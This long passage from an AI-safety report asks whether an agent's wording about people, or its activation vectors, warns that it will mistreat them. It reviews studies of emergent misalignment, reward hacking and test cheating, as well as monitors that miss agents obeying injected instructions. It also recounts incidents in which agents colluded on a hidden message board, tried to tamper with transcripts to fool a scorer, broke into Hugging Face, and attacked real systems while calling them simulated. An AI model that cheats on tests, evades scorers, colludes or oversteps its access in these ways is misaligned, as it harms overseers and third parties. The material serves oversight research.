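The contrasting instructions should describe the same job in equal detail. One might read, "A customer's loss is a reason to act, even when it costs the shop money," and the other, "A customer's loss is a reason to act only when it costs the shop money." The agent would write notes on identical cases under each instruction, and a judge would score each note for disregard. If only the uncaring instruction asked for short, formal notes, the vector might measure style rather than disregard.

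Some models may refuse to write the uncaring notes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced no examples when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and applied it to the original. The wording above might avoid refusals, since it describes a priority and doesn't ask for malice.

The finished vector would have to pass several tests:

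- **Chance.** The overseer should compare the vector with random directions and with vectors built from shuffled labels. In Cadile's small test, one random direction in 20 ranked empathetic text above the rest at least 86% of the time, so a high score can be luck.
- **Target.** Notes that dismiss Maria should score higher than notes that dismiss a faulty printer or another agent. Otherwise the vector measures general negativity.
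- **Reading.** The score should stay low when a considerate agent reads an abusive email. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) points out that the direction for empathy in text a model reads need not match the direction for empathy in text it writes.
- **Conduct.** On cases that played no part in building the vector, a higher score should come before later or smaller refunds, even when the instructions are the same.
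- **Steering.** Adding the vector should make the agent treat customers worse. *Detection != Reliable Control* found that directions which detected empathy well produced, at most, partial changes when added to a model.

Activation along a vector for denying that people have minds could rise because a developer had strengthened safety training, so this also needs to be checked. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) studied a direction for attributing mental qualities. After the models were trained to follow instructions, this direction pointed strongly away from their direction for safety. A comparison direction, for non-mental qualities of the same subjects, did not change significantly.

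The overseer would also have to repeat the tests after every major change to the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from successive stages of one model's training and applied them to another open model, Apertus-8B. The sycophancy vector from about 84 billion tokens into training already worked in Apertus-8B, but the impoliteness vector from the same stage had almost no effect.

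### Activations and wording compared

In principle, activations contain nothing that the model's full input does not, provided the parameters stay fixed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, expresses this as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is the later behaviour, A is the activation and O is everything the model has read. I is mutual information, as in the argument about closed groups of agents. The model calculates A from O, so an ideal reader of O would learn nothing more from A. Real readers are not ideal, and the model has already done much of the work of interpreting the text, which is why activations can still help in practice.

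How much activations add to reading the text depends on how the agent drifted. If its parameters are fixed and its stored notes have changed, the cause is in the text, and activations only make it easier to find. If a developer has retrained the model, the same text can produce different activations and conduct, so reading the text would not reveal the change until the model wrote something new. The strongest results for internal signals, from Chen and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, both come from retrained models.

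| | Wording | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone who can read the notes | The developer, or anyone running an open model |
| Cost of setting up | A coding scheme and labelled examples | About 10 GPU-hours per trait for a full sweep, plus validation |
| Cost of running | Low for word lists, higher for a language model that reads every note | Very low, since the model computes activations anyway |
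| Earliest sign found | In human Diplomacy games, about nine days | One turn in conversation, or a lower share of bad data in fine-tuning |
| Likely false alarm | A new template or privacy rule | Reading about someone else's hostility, or playing a character |
| Likely miss | Polite or composed neglect | A trait for which nobody has built a vector |

The setup figure is for a sweep by Zeng and colleagues that also steered the model at many layers and strengths, so the figure for extracting one vector would be lower. A retailer that rents a closed model can't see the model's activations. It could run the agent's notes through an open model and read that model's activations, as Cadile used Phi-3 to score text by Claude and GPT-4. But this measures the notes rather than the agent that wrote them.

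Activations can be more informative than an agent's writing when the writing stays calm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of Sofroniew and colleagues' study, describes coding tasks that Claude could not complete honestly. Strengthening the vector for "desperate" increased cheating, in some cases while the reasoning remained composed and methodical. Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors as an early warning.

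Readings of the same vector can also be misleading. In a test involving blackmail, it first rose while Claude read desperate emails from an executive, before Claude had chosen to do anything. It rose again as Claude decided to blackmail him and fell when Claude returned to routine emails. The emotion vectors mostly reflect the current passage, so a single high reading is weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

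A monitor can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. Gao tested whether activations could predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Attempts in which the agent obeyed scored higher than safe ones about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao treats this result as provisional because the test required at least 40 such cases. In two other tests, on single requests to a model, adding activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

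### Using each signal to check the other

An overseer with access to both signals could find out whether a change comes from the model or from its notes. Suppose the retailer's agent receives a light round of fine-tuning in May, and its notes about customers also become colder that month. The overseer runs the March and May versions of the model on the March and May notes, using the same vector for disregard each time. The scores here are invented:

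| | March notes | May notes |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| May model | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Changing the notes raises the score by 0.7 with either model, while changing the model raises it by 0.1. The notes are the more likely cause, so the overseer should rewrite them and see whether refunds improve. If changing the model had made the larger difference, rewriting the notes would hide the symptom without fixing the cause. The comparison works only if the two models are similar enough for one vector to mean the same thing in both.

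Disagreement between the wording and the score for disregard is also informative. If the notes switch from names to ticket numbers but the score stays flat on a fixed set of cases, a new template or privacy rule becomes a more plausible explanation. If the score rises while the wording stays friendly, the overseer should look closely at what the agent has done for customers. A friendly note about keeping Maria quiet until the quarter closes should raise the score if the vector works.

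Agreement between the vector and a text monitor is weaker evidence than it seems. The overseer builds the vector from examples that a language model has scored by their wording, so both may make the same mistake, such as responding to brevity instead of attitude. Removing names and keywords from the test notes, as Cadile did with words about empathy, would show how much both rely on the same words.

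An overseer can also use a quick check of activations to choose which notes a language model should read in full. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes systems in which such a check passes only suspicious cases to a language model. In one system for detecting misuse, this achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the quick check alone. The same arrangement would suit an agent's notes, but the first check would miss any kind of disregard its vectors did not cover, so the overseer should also send some unflagged notes for a full reading.

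Developers should not train on either signal, because the model could learn to conceal its attitude, a danger Davies and Bearman describe. Anthropic raises the same concern about training a model to suppress emotional expression. If a developer did penalize phrases such as "a source of friction", a vector not used in that training might still show that the agent's disposition had not improved.

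## Experiments that compare what models say about people with what they do

A change in an agent's notes or activations is a useful warning only if worse treatment of people tends to follow. Several experiments have compared what a model says with what it does, although none involved an agent quite like the retailer's. In some, researchers retrained a model to do something harmful and recorded how its statements changed. In others, they changed its working conditions or how they described the people it dealt with. In still others, they asked models about their traits or values and then gave them choices to make.

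### Hostile statements after training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the assistant in every example wrote insecure code that the user had not asked for and gave no warning about it.

The retrained model also gave bad answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model expressed a willingness to harm and kill humans and a desire to take over the world. The training data contained no such statements. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and OpenAI later linked it to a "toxic persona" feature inside the model.

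Betley and colleagues got bad answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Both figures include other bad answers, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, so threats against humans were rarer.

Insecure code can harm the people who use it, so the training changed the model's conduct as well as its statements. This fits the idea that the two changes share a cause. It doesn't show that the statements can serve as a warning, because the developer had trained the harmful conduct directly and could have found it by reading the code.

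### Whether the words or the acts came first

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They saved copies of the open models every few steps during fine-tuning to see when each change appeared. They tested how well each copy had learned to write insecure code and asked it to finish 240 sentences on subjects such as violence, deception and human safety. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

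The models' conduct became harmful before their language did. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill before the sentences they completed became significantly worse than those of models trained on secure code. In one DeepSeek run, the model reached that point by step 8 of 40. Wang and colleagues saw a similar order at OpenAI, where security holes in a model's code rose above the normal level slightly before broader misalignment did.

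An overseer who waited for hostile statements would therefore have noticed the change late. But this order may partly reflect the experiment's design, since the researchers rewarded insecure code from the first step and never rewarded hostile statements. The model's sentences could also have started to change earlier, by amounts too small to be statistically significant. An agent that drifts during ordinary work might change in a different order.

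When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, the gap largely disappeared. All 12 models became misaligned on the sentence test, and the change appeared on average at 38.6% progress. The models were already learning to give bad advice by then, so their words and behavior are better described as changing together, and the words did not change first here either. Reckless advice and the test sentences both concern people's safety, whereas insecure code is only indirectly connected to it.

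If the retailer's agent learns to neglect customers, its wording about customers might change at about the same time, even if its remarks about humanity in general change much later or not at all.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the bad training examples. The closer the question, the more malicious the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and training data. They also found no single direction for misalignment that carried over from one retrained model to another, and they dispute the explanation that the model takes on an evil persona.

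If they are right, the same cause can still shape both what a model says and what it does, but perhaps only in situations that resemble the training. Asking the retailer's agent what it thinks of humans would then be a poor test, and reading its notes on delayed refunds would be a better one.

Models can also become less truthful without making hostile statements. Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether models trained on insecure code gave more false answers to factual questions. Of the 13 training runs in which truthfulness declined, only five also produced significantly more misaligned sentences, so a monitor for hostility would have missed the other eight.

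Even the original effect was uncommon among open models. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs with insecure code, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Experiments on small models may therefore miss a link between what models say and what they do that exists in larger ones.

### Safety training that improves the words

Developers who find a misaligned model will usually try to correct it, but the correction may work only in some settings. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to reward hack in coding environments. That is, it learned to get high scores without doing the tasks, for instance by exploiting flaws in the tests that grade programs. It also became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in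 similar chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

This is a serious problem for the proposed monitor. If the retailer's agent neglected refunds and wrote about customers as a nuisance, training it on polite conversations could stop the remarks without changing how it uses the refund system. As the first section explained, correcting the wording can hide a shared cause of the remarks and the neglect. Anthropic's result shows that an ordinary safety training method can do this even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything.

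Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, because the model misbehaves only in contexts that resemble its bad training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterward, the models could look aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

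In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the good and bad examples together. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, the figure was 25.0%, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

These tests compare one kind of text with another, so they are weaker evidence about conduct than Anthropic's agent tasks. They do show that a small change to a prompt can make a hidden problem reappear. The retailer should test its agent with the same tools, file formats and instructions it uses at work, since a friendly interview could miss the problem.

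Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, measured how far different signs of misalignment reverse after retraining. They made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them on the right answers. At each stage, they asked the models how they would prefer to act in hypothetical situations and how harmful they were. They also scored the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or illegal advice. The table shows averages for the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

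| Measure | After wrong answers | After right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intentions the model states | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Harmfulness the model attributes to itself | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Harmfulness of its responses | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Stated intentions fell by 90%, but the harmfulness of the responses fell by only 39%. Most of that gap came from the two smaller models. In the full-size GPT-4.1, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The measures also differ in severity, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten responses to each provocative prompt.

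The same study contains the best evidence for using what models say to predict what they do. Across 15 versions of the models, including some trained on insecure code, the harmfulness of responses correlated at 0.90 with stated intentions and at 0.79 with self-ratings, as would be expected if they had a shared cause. But the researchers asked direct questions and scored written responses, whereas an overseer would be reading unprompted notes to predict what an agent does with its tools. They also took all the measurements at the same stages of training, so the correlations don't show how far in advance a change in what models say would warn of a change in behaviour.

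### Cheating without hostile talk

Training can also change a model's behavior without making it produce hostile statements. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the small open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect with programming tasks that had contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating.

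The models learned to cheat despite the rule. Khursheed and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in conversations that rewarded following the rules, including some about not gaming a metric. These conversations made up about a quarter of the training but did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks.

The rules did reduce cheating on short written tasks, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful". Models that had learned the rules cheated on these tasks about half as often as a model that had received only the coding training. Much as in Anthropic's study, good conduct carried over to tasks that looked like conversation but not to work as a coding agent.

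Extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero throughout, so a monitor looking for threats against humans would have flagged nothing while the original model's rate of cheating on one set of tasks rose from 3% to 38%. This result comes from only one small model, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models at least ten times larger. The cheating also had no particular victim, so the agent had little reason to mention people.

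In another part of the study, the models did change how they wrote about rules. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Models that had already learned the rules argued in their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The model without that earlier training did so before 34% of its harmful answers. An agent handling a refund could similarly write that "the deadline does not cover this case" while referring to the customer politely and by name.

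### Dividing points between groups

The experiments described so far changed a model's parameters, but *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) changed only whom the agents thought they were dealing with. It adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people divide rewards between members of two arbitrary groups and often favour their own.

The researchers created 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini and described each one as a student. In every trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version of the table, column 1 gave 19 points to a member of the agent's own group and took 14 from a member of the other group. Column 7 took two points from each, and column 13 was the reverse of column 1. The agent itself received nothing, whichever column it chose.

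An agent with no preference should choose columns near the middle. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average was indeed close to 7. The next table shows the average column when the recipients came from different groups. Lower numbers mean more favouritism towards the agent's own group.

| Cost to the other group of favouring one's own | Other group described as agents | Other group described as humans |
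|---|---|---|
| About twice the gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group when the others were also agents, but not when the researchers described the others as humans. The bias returned when the researchers manipulated the agents' belief that they were dealing with real people.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which applies only when a model believes a human is involved. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. It also covered only one small, fairly old model and used an artificial game.

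Of the three ways to connect words and conduct, this is closest to the one in which stored words cause the change. A description supplied by someone else changed what the agents did, as a label did for the people who set electric shocks in the 1975 experiment. The worry for the retailer is that an agent reading "ticket 4417" might overlook that a person is waiting. A customer-service agent presumably knows that its customers are human, though, and nobody tested whether replacing a name with a number weakens the protection. Stating plainly in each file that the case concerns a real person would be an easy precaution.

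One agent justified an extreme choice by saying that it wanted "to support my own group member the most". When both recipients belonged to the other group, the same agent chose an equal split and explained that it was fair. The agent was therefore open about its bias, but it gave the explanation with the decision, too late to be a warning. The explanation also contained no insult. The agent talked about loyalty to its own group and said little about the student who lost 14 points.

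### Agents under repetitive work

In 2026, researchers tested whether bad working conditions can change what agents say. The article *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document.

Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate summaries five or six times, and the manager told them only that the work still didn't fully meet the requirements. The researchers also varied whether pay was equal, whether the manager was respectful or curt, and whether agents that performed poorly risked being shut down and replaced. Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

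Repetitive work made agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The average shift was small, about 2% to 5%, or at most roughly a third of a point. It was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. The manager's tone and the pay made no big difference.

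The researchers then ran a smaller follow-up in which agents wrote a note for a future version of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents read the notes and then did the easier version of the work. Those whose predecessors had done repetitive work still expressed more critical attitudes on average.

This fits the stored-words explanation, at least for attitudes, because the parameters had not changed and so the effect had to come through the notes. It also shows that a note can carry an attitude without stating it. Such an attitude would be hard to find with a list of suspect words.

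However, the researchers did not measure whether the agents' later conduct changed. They suggest that agents who consider a system unfair might shirk or sabotage their work, but leave that question for later research. In one note, Gemini warned its successor about arbitrary rules and the frustration of going unheard, but advised it to "simply execute the task as given". An overseer might reasonably flag that note for its bitter tone, even though an agent that followed its advice would do the work.

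The agents may also have been playing a role. The researchers acknowledge that some of the writing showed awareness of being in a study, and a story about an exploited worker suggests an obvious role for a language model to play. If so, the attitudes might disappear in ordinary work, or they might just as easily appear whenever an agent's real work resembles the story. And because the survey questions were about employers and society, the results don't show whether the agents would care less about a retailer's customers.

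### Stated values and actual choices

The link between what models say and what they do looks weaker in models that nobody has retrained to behave badly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tested them on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Psychologists have found that certain traits go with certain behaviours in humans. For example, people who describe themselves as agreeable tend to conform more to others' opinions.

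In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is a demanding test, because a trait could reliably predict a model's behaviour but in the opposite direction from the one seen in people. Even so, an overseer can't assume that a model which describes itself as kind will act as a kind person would.

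Larger models did somewhat better. The predicted direction was right 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. The study included no reasoning models, and all its models are now well behind the best available, so the match between what models say and what they do may have improved since.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt a persona. A model told to be agreeable described itself as much more agreeable, but its tendency to give in to a user's opinion barely changed. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control changed the questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on risk-taking. These results suggest that an owner who edits an agent's persona file could change its wording enough to set off an alarm, even though the agent treats people as before.

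The persona result doesn't hold for every kind of character or conduct. A model playing Lu and colleagues' demon, for example, gave harmful answers. An agreeable or self-controlled character is a much milder change, but it might still affect how a model treats a customer, even if it doesn't affect how many cards the model turns over in a gambling game.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) covers values instead of personality. The researchers asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in settings that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. In a separate test, the models chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that opposed it, from a full set of 14,784 actions. In one case, a model disagreed with valuing social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for its team and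 enforce its own deadlines.

The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues consider this gap substantial. But the models agreed with the values in about 70% to 80% of responses, and at those rates two unrelated answers would conflict in about 32% to 42% of cases. The models' stated values therefore helped predict their choices, though far from reliably.

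The "actions" were also sentences that a model could pick from a pair. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) came somewhat closer to real conduct by having models write dialogue in 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue consistently departed from the models' stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. A considerate chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that considerate treatment will follow. Still, writing dialogue sets back a model's task much less than giving a refund that reduces the shop's balance.

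The difference between these results and the correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 that Vaugrante and colleagues found probably comes from how much the models varied. Vaugrante and colleagues compared normal models with ones that training had made severely misaligned, so almost any measure of misalignment would correlate with the others. Han and colleagues compared only roughly normal models. The highest correlations for persona vectors had the same weakness as those of Vaugrante and colleagues.

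An overseer looking for early drift needs to detect small differences, so the weaker results are probably the better guide. But they are not conclusive, because they come from questionnaires rather than working notes. The retailer's agent writes about Maria to get its work done, and nobody has asked it to describe its own character. Its notes could be more revealing than survey answers, or they could be shaped almost entirely by the form it has to fill in.

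### Following the same agents over time

No published study seems to have tracked how a set of agents wrote about people over weeks or months, and then checked whether the agents whose wording changed later treated people worse. This is the evidence most needed for the proposed monitor. Vaugrante and colleagues followed the same models through several rounds of training, but they measured words and behaviour together at each stage.

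The points experiment may already have produced some of the data needed for this comparison. Its agents stored written reflections in memory, and Wang and colleagues tracked their choices through early, middle and late trials. When both groups consisted of agents, the favouritism grew steadily. The researchers attribute this to the agents' reflections and memory reinforcing the bias. But they quote the reasons for only three decisions and don't report whether an agent's early reflections predicted its later choices. Anyone with the full records could test that, and check whether the reflections predicted anything that the early choices did not. The result would concern bias against other agents, since the agents showed no bias against humans until the researchers interfered.

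The overwork experiment would need only one more task, in which the new agents handle a set of identical refund requests after reading their predecessors' notes. The researchers could compare how many requests the agents paid and how soon. If agents with bitter notes paid later, the researchers could then rewrite the notes without the bitterness and see whether the delay disappeared.

Drift that arises on its own would be harder to study than drift caused by training, because most agents may never drift and researchers would have to run a great many to catch a few that do. But when researchers cause drift through training, whether an agent's words or its actions change first may depend on what they chose to train, as the experiments with insecure code and medical advice suggest.

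## The Hugging Face intrusion: serious harm with little talk of humans

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems and left a long record of what they wrote during the intrusion. Outside researchers have since studied that record. It gives some idea of what a monitor tracking how agents refer to humans would have picked up before serious harm, but it can't show whether the agents' wording changed over months of work.

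### The message board and the attack

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. While looking for ways to cheat, agents that got stuck discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

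In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research describe what happened next. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code in Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

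The agents were mainly trying to pass their test. They had already found a way to produce the secret answers, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

### How the agents referred to one another and to people

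Nobody has published a count of the human references in these transcripts. The published excerpts are a poor basis for one, because OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The rest are paraphrases, which can change the words a monitor would count.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search about 1,300 transcripts. Their twelve searches of the full set included one each for agents helping peers, deceiving humans and alerting humans, but none for insults or other wording about people. The excerpts may therefore exaggerate how much the agents wrote about their peers, and the absence of insults in them is weak evidence that there were none. Knowing what the agents did also makes it easy to see warnings in what they wrote.

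The raw excerpts do show strong interest in other agents. One agent that had just discovered the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" Another noted that the attack went beyond its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third wrote, "We should obey collective," while considering an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task.

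The agents mainly worked against the scorer. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and whenever the researchers saw an agent give a reason, the reason was to fool the scorer. The researchers found a few attempts to mislead people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious code, but they considered reasoning about evading humans rare and weak. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

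In the excerpts, the agents mostly mention people as a source of permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. The search for agents that thought about alerting a human found only three to six real examples, and none of those agents did so. One found what it called a "massive real HF security breach" and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

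### The email the agents didn't send

In one exchange, the agents seem to have held back because they were thinking of a particular person. An agent had gained access to email credentials on a hacked system and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It hesitated because "emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating a person to get past security. The agent asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent didn't send it.

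The agent that vetoed the polite email to a researcher went by 38148C. An agent with the same handle found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files on the company's servers, so the agent that objected to the email was apparently also central to the break-in.

This fits the experiment in which people were less willing to break a stranger's thumb when they knew his name and a few details about him. It also fits the points experiment, in which agents stopped favouring their own group when the other group was human. But the agent may have objected to social engineering because it was forbidden, whoever the target was. Two other agents held back without mentioning anyone in particular. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and the other avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks.

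Other agents asked for access to private datasets through Hugging Face's website, where a person might also have to approve the request. One chose a stolen account for this because it looked well established and so more likely to be approved. Anyone who read that request would have been a real person, like the researcher, but nobody is reported to have vetoed it.

### What each kind of monitor would have shown

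Searching these transcripts for a list of dehumanizing words might have produced many matches in language about other agents. One agent called the group a "swarm". Agents described those that had seen a forbidden answer as "poisoned" and asked them to "sacrifice" their own runs. One agent urged another to go through with a risky experiment because the other agent had no score left to lose and the result "saves hundreds". This is instrumental framing because it treats an agent as a means. None of the published excerpts uses such language about humans.

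A monitor for obstacle framing would have had the opposite problem. The scorer, security scanners and network blocks stood in the agents' way, but complaints about them don't count as references to humans. An overseer could count complaints about automated checks too, since people set them up to enforce their rules. That would probably have raised an alarm early, but it would also turn the monitor into an ordinary cheating detector, which doesn't depend on how agents refer to people.

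Solidarity among agents gave more warning. It was plain within hours of the first messages on July 8, about two days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. The lead time was much shorter for agents that found the board during the attack, because they joined in quickly.

Agents cited access to the scorer or information about it far more often than solidarity as a reason for joining. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as wanting this access or information and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

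Agents can also talk about peers for innocent reasons. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and agents using it properly could easily write about helping one another. Counting "we" would be even less useful, because agents often used it to mean only themselves. For example, one agent wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero" when deciding whether to give up its run.

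A more specific sign would be a change in whose permission the agents sought. On the board, agents issued holds, vetoes and approvals, which others often obeyed. One agent that had obtained access to a cloud service reasoned that the board had not prohibited using it. A monitor could record whom an agent names when considering whether an action is allowed. If the agent used to name the user or the developer and now names other agents, humans have lost some of their authority over it, even if it still writes about them politely. Nobody seems to have tested this measure. It would also have to improve on monitors that check the agent's reasoning for misconduct in general. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

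Omission best describes the incident. Hundreds of agents took part in an attack on a company, and almost none considered telling a human. In the published reasoning about the attack, the agents repeatedly mention tokens, servers and scorers, but almost never the staff who would have to repair the damage or the customers whose data might be exposed.

The omission rate defined earlier would still have missed some of this, because it only measures whether the reasoning mentions any person. The agent that wrote about what "the user" had authorized did mention a person, but not one the attack would harm. A better measure would be whether the reasoning mentions anyone the action affects.

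Even that measure might not have distinguished the attackers from other agents. An agent breaking into a test program has no victim to mention, so agents that never left their assigned tasks probably also omitted people often from the start. OpenAI could compare those agents with the 700 that joined the attack. If both groups omitted people equally often, omission would be useless as a warning sign in this setting.

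OpenAI could also look for drift in its training records. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious unauthorized communication between them rose sharply. Counting references to humans in those records would show whether agents mentioned people less often before these behaviours increased.

### Claude and the "simulated" internet

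On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth in September. The instructions in each test said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

Anthropic first said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that Claude had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. An overseer reading an agent's notes could easily make the same mistake.

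| Model | How its reasoning described the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet, with security scanners as scripted actors | Published malicious software and entered a company's database |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet containing other competitors' test machines | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
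| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real website that was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took over an outside system and read one person's private information |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. In its reasoning, the model treated 72% of the outputs it received as part of a simulation and clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to be evidence of real systems. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

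Thinking about real people does not always hold agents back. Opus 4.7 counted 433 accounts on the website, called their owners "real app users", and went on searching their data. Information about permission affected it much more. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident, Opus 4.7 acted against the website in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed a real business several years old lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition in the instructions lowered it to zero. The agents at OpenAI may likewise have dropped the email because it broke a rule they recognised, rather than because they were thinking about the researcher.

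### Whether "simulated" is a warning sign

Calling a person simulated doesn't fit any of the seven classes in the coding scheme well. It goes further than mechanistic framing because it denies that there is a person at all. An agent can do this without hostility, and if the claim were true, the agent would have no one to harm. In a related result from the points experiment, agents' bias against a human group returned when researchers manipulated the agents' belief that real people were involved.

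Anthropic tested how common this wording was by recreating the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. It did not describe both the systems and the people as real in any harmful run, so a monitor for this kind of talk would have flagged every one.

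Such an alarm might also have flagged many harmless runs. The model was right that the environment was simulated, and newer Claude models sometimes called it fake without doing anything severely harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened, so the alarm's precision is unknown.

In the real incident, the wording appeared long before the harm. Around its 80th action, Mythos 5 noted that a website's defences resembled those of the real internet, then concluded that it was probably dealing with a simulation. It published the malicious software around its 1,400th action. It had already decided on the plan by about its 70th action, so the wording would have warned of the harm without revealing the intention any earlier.

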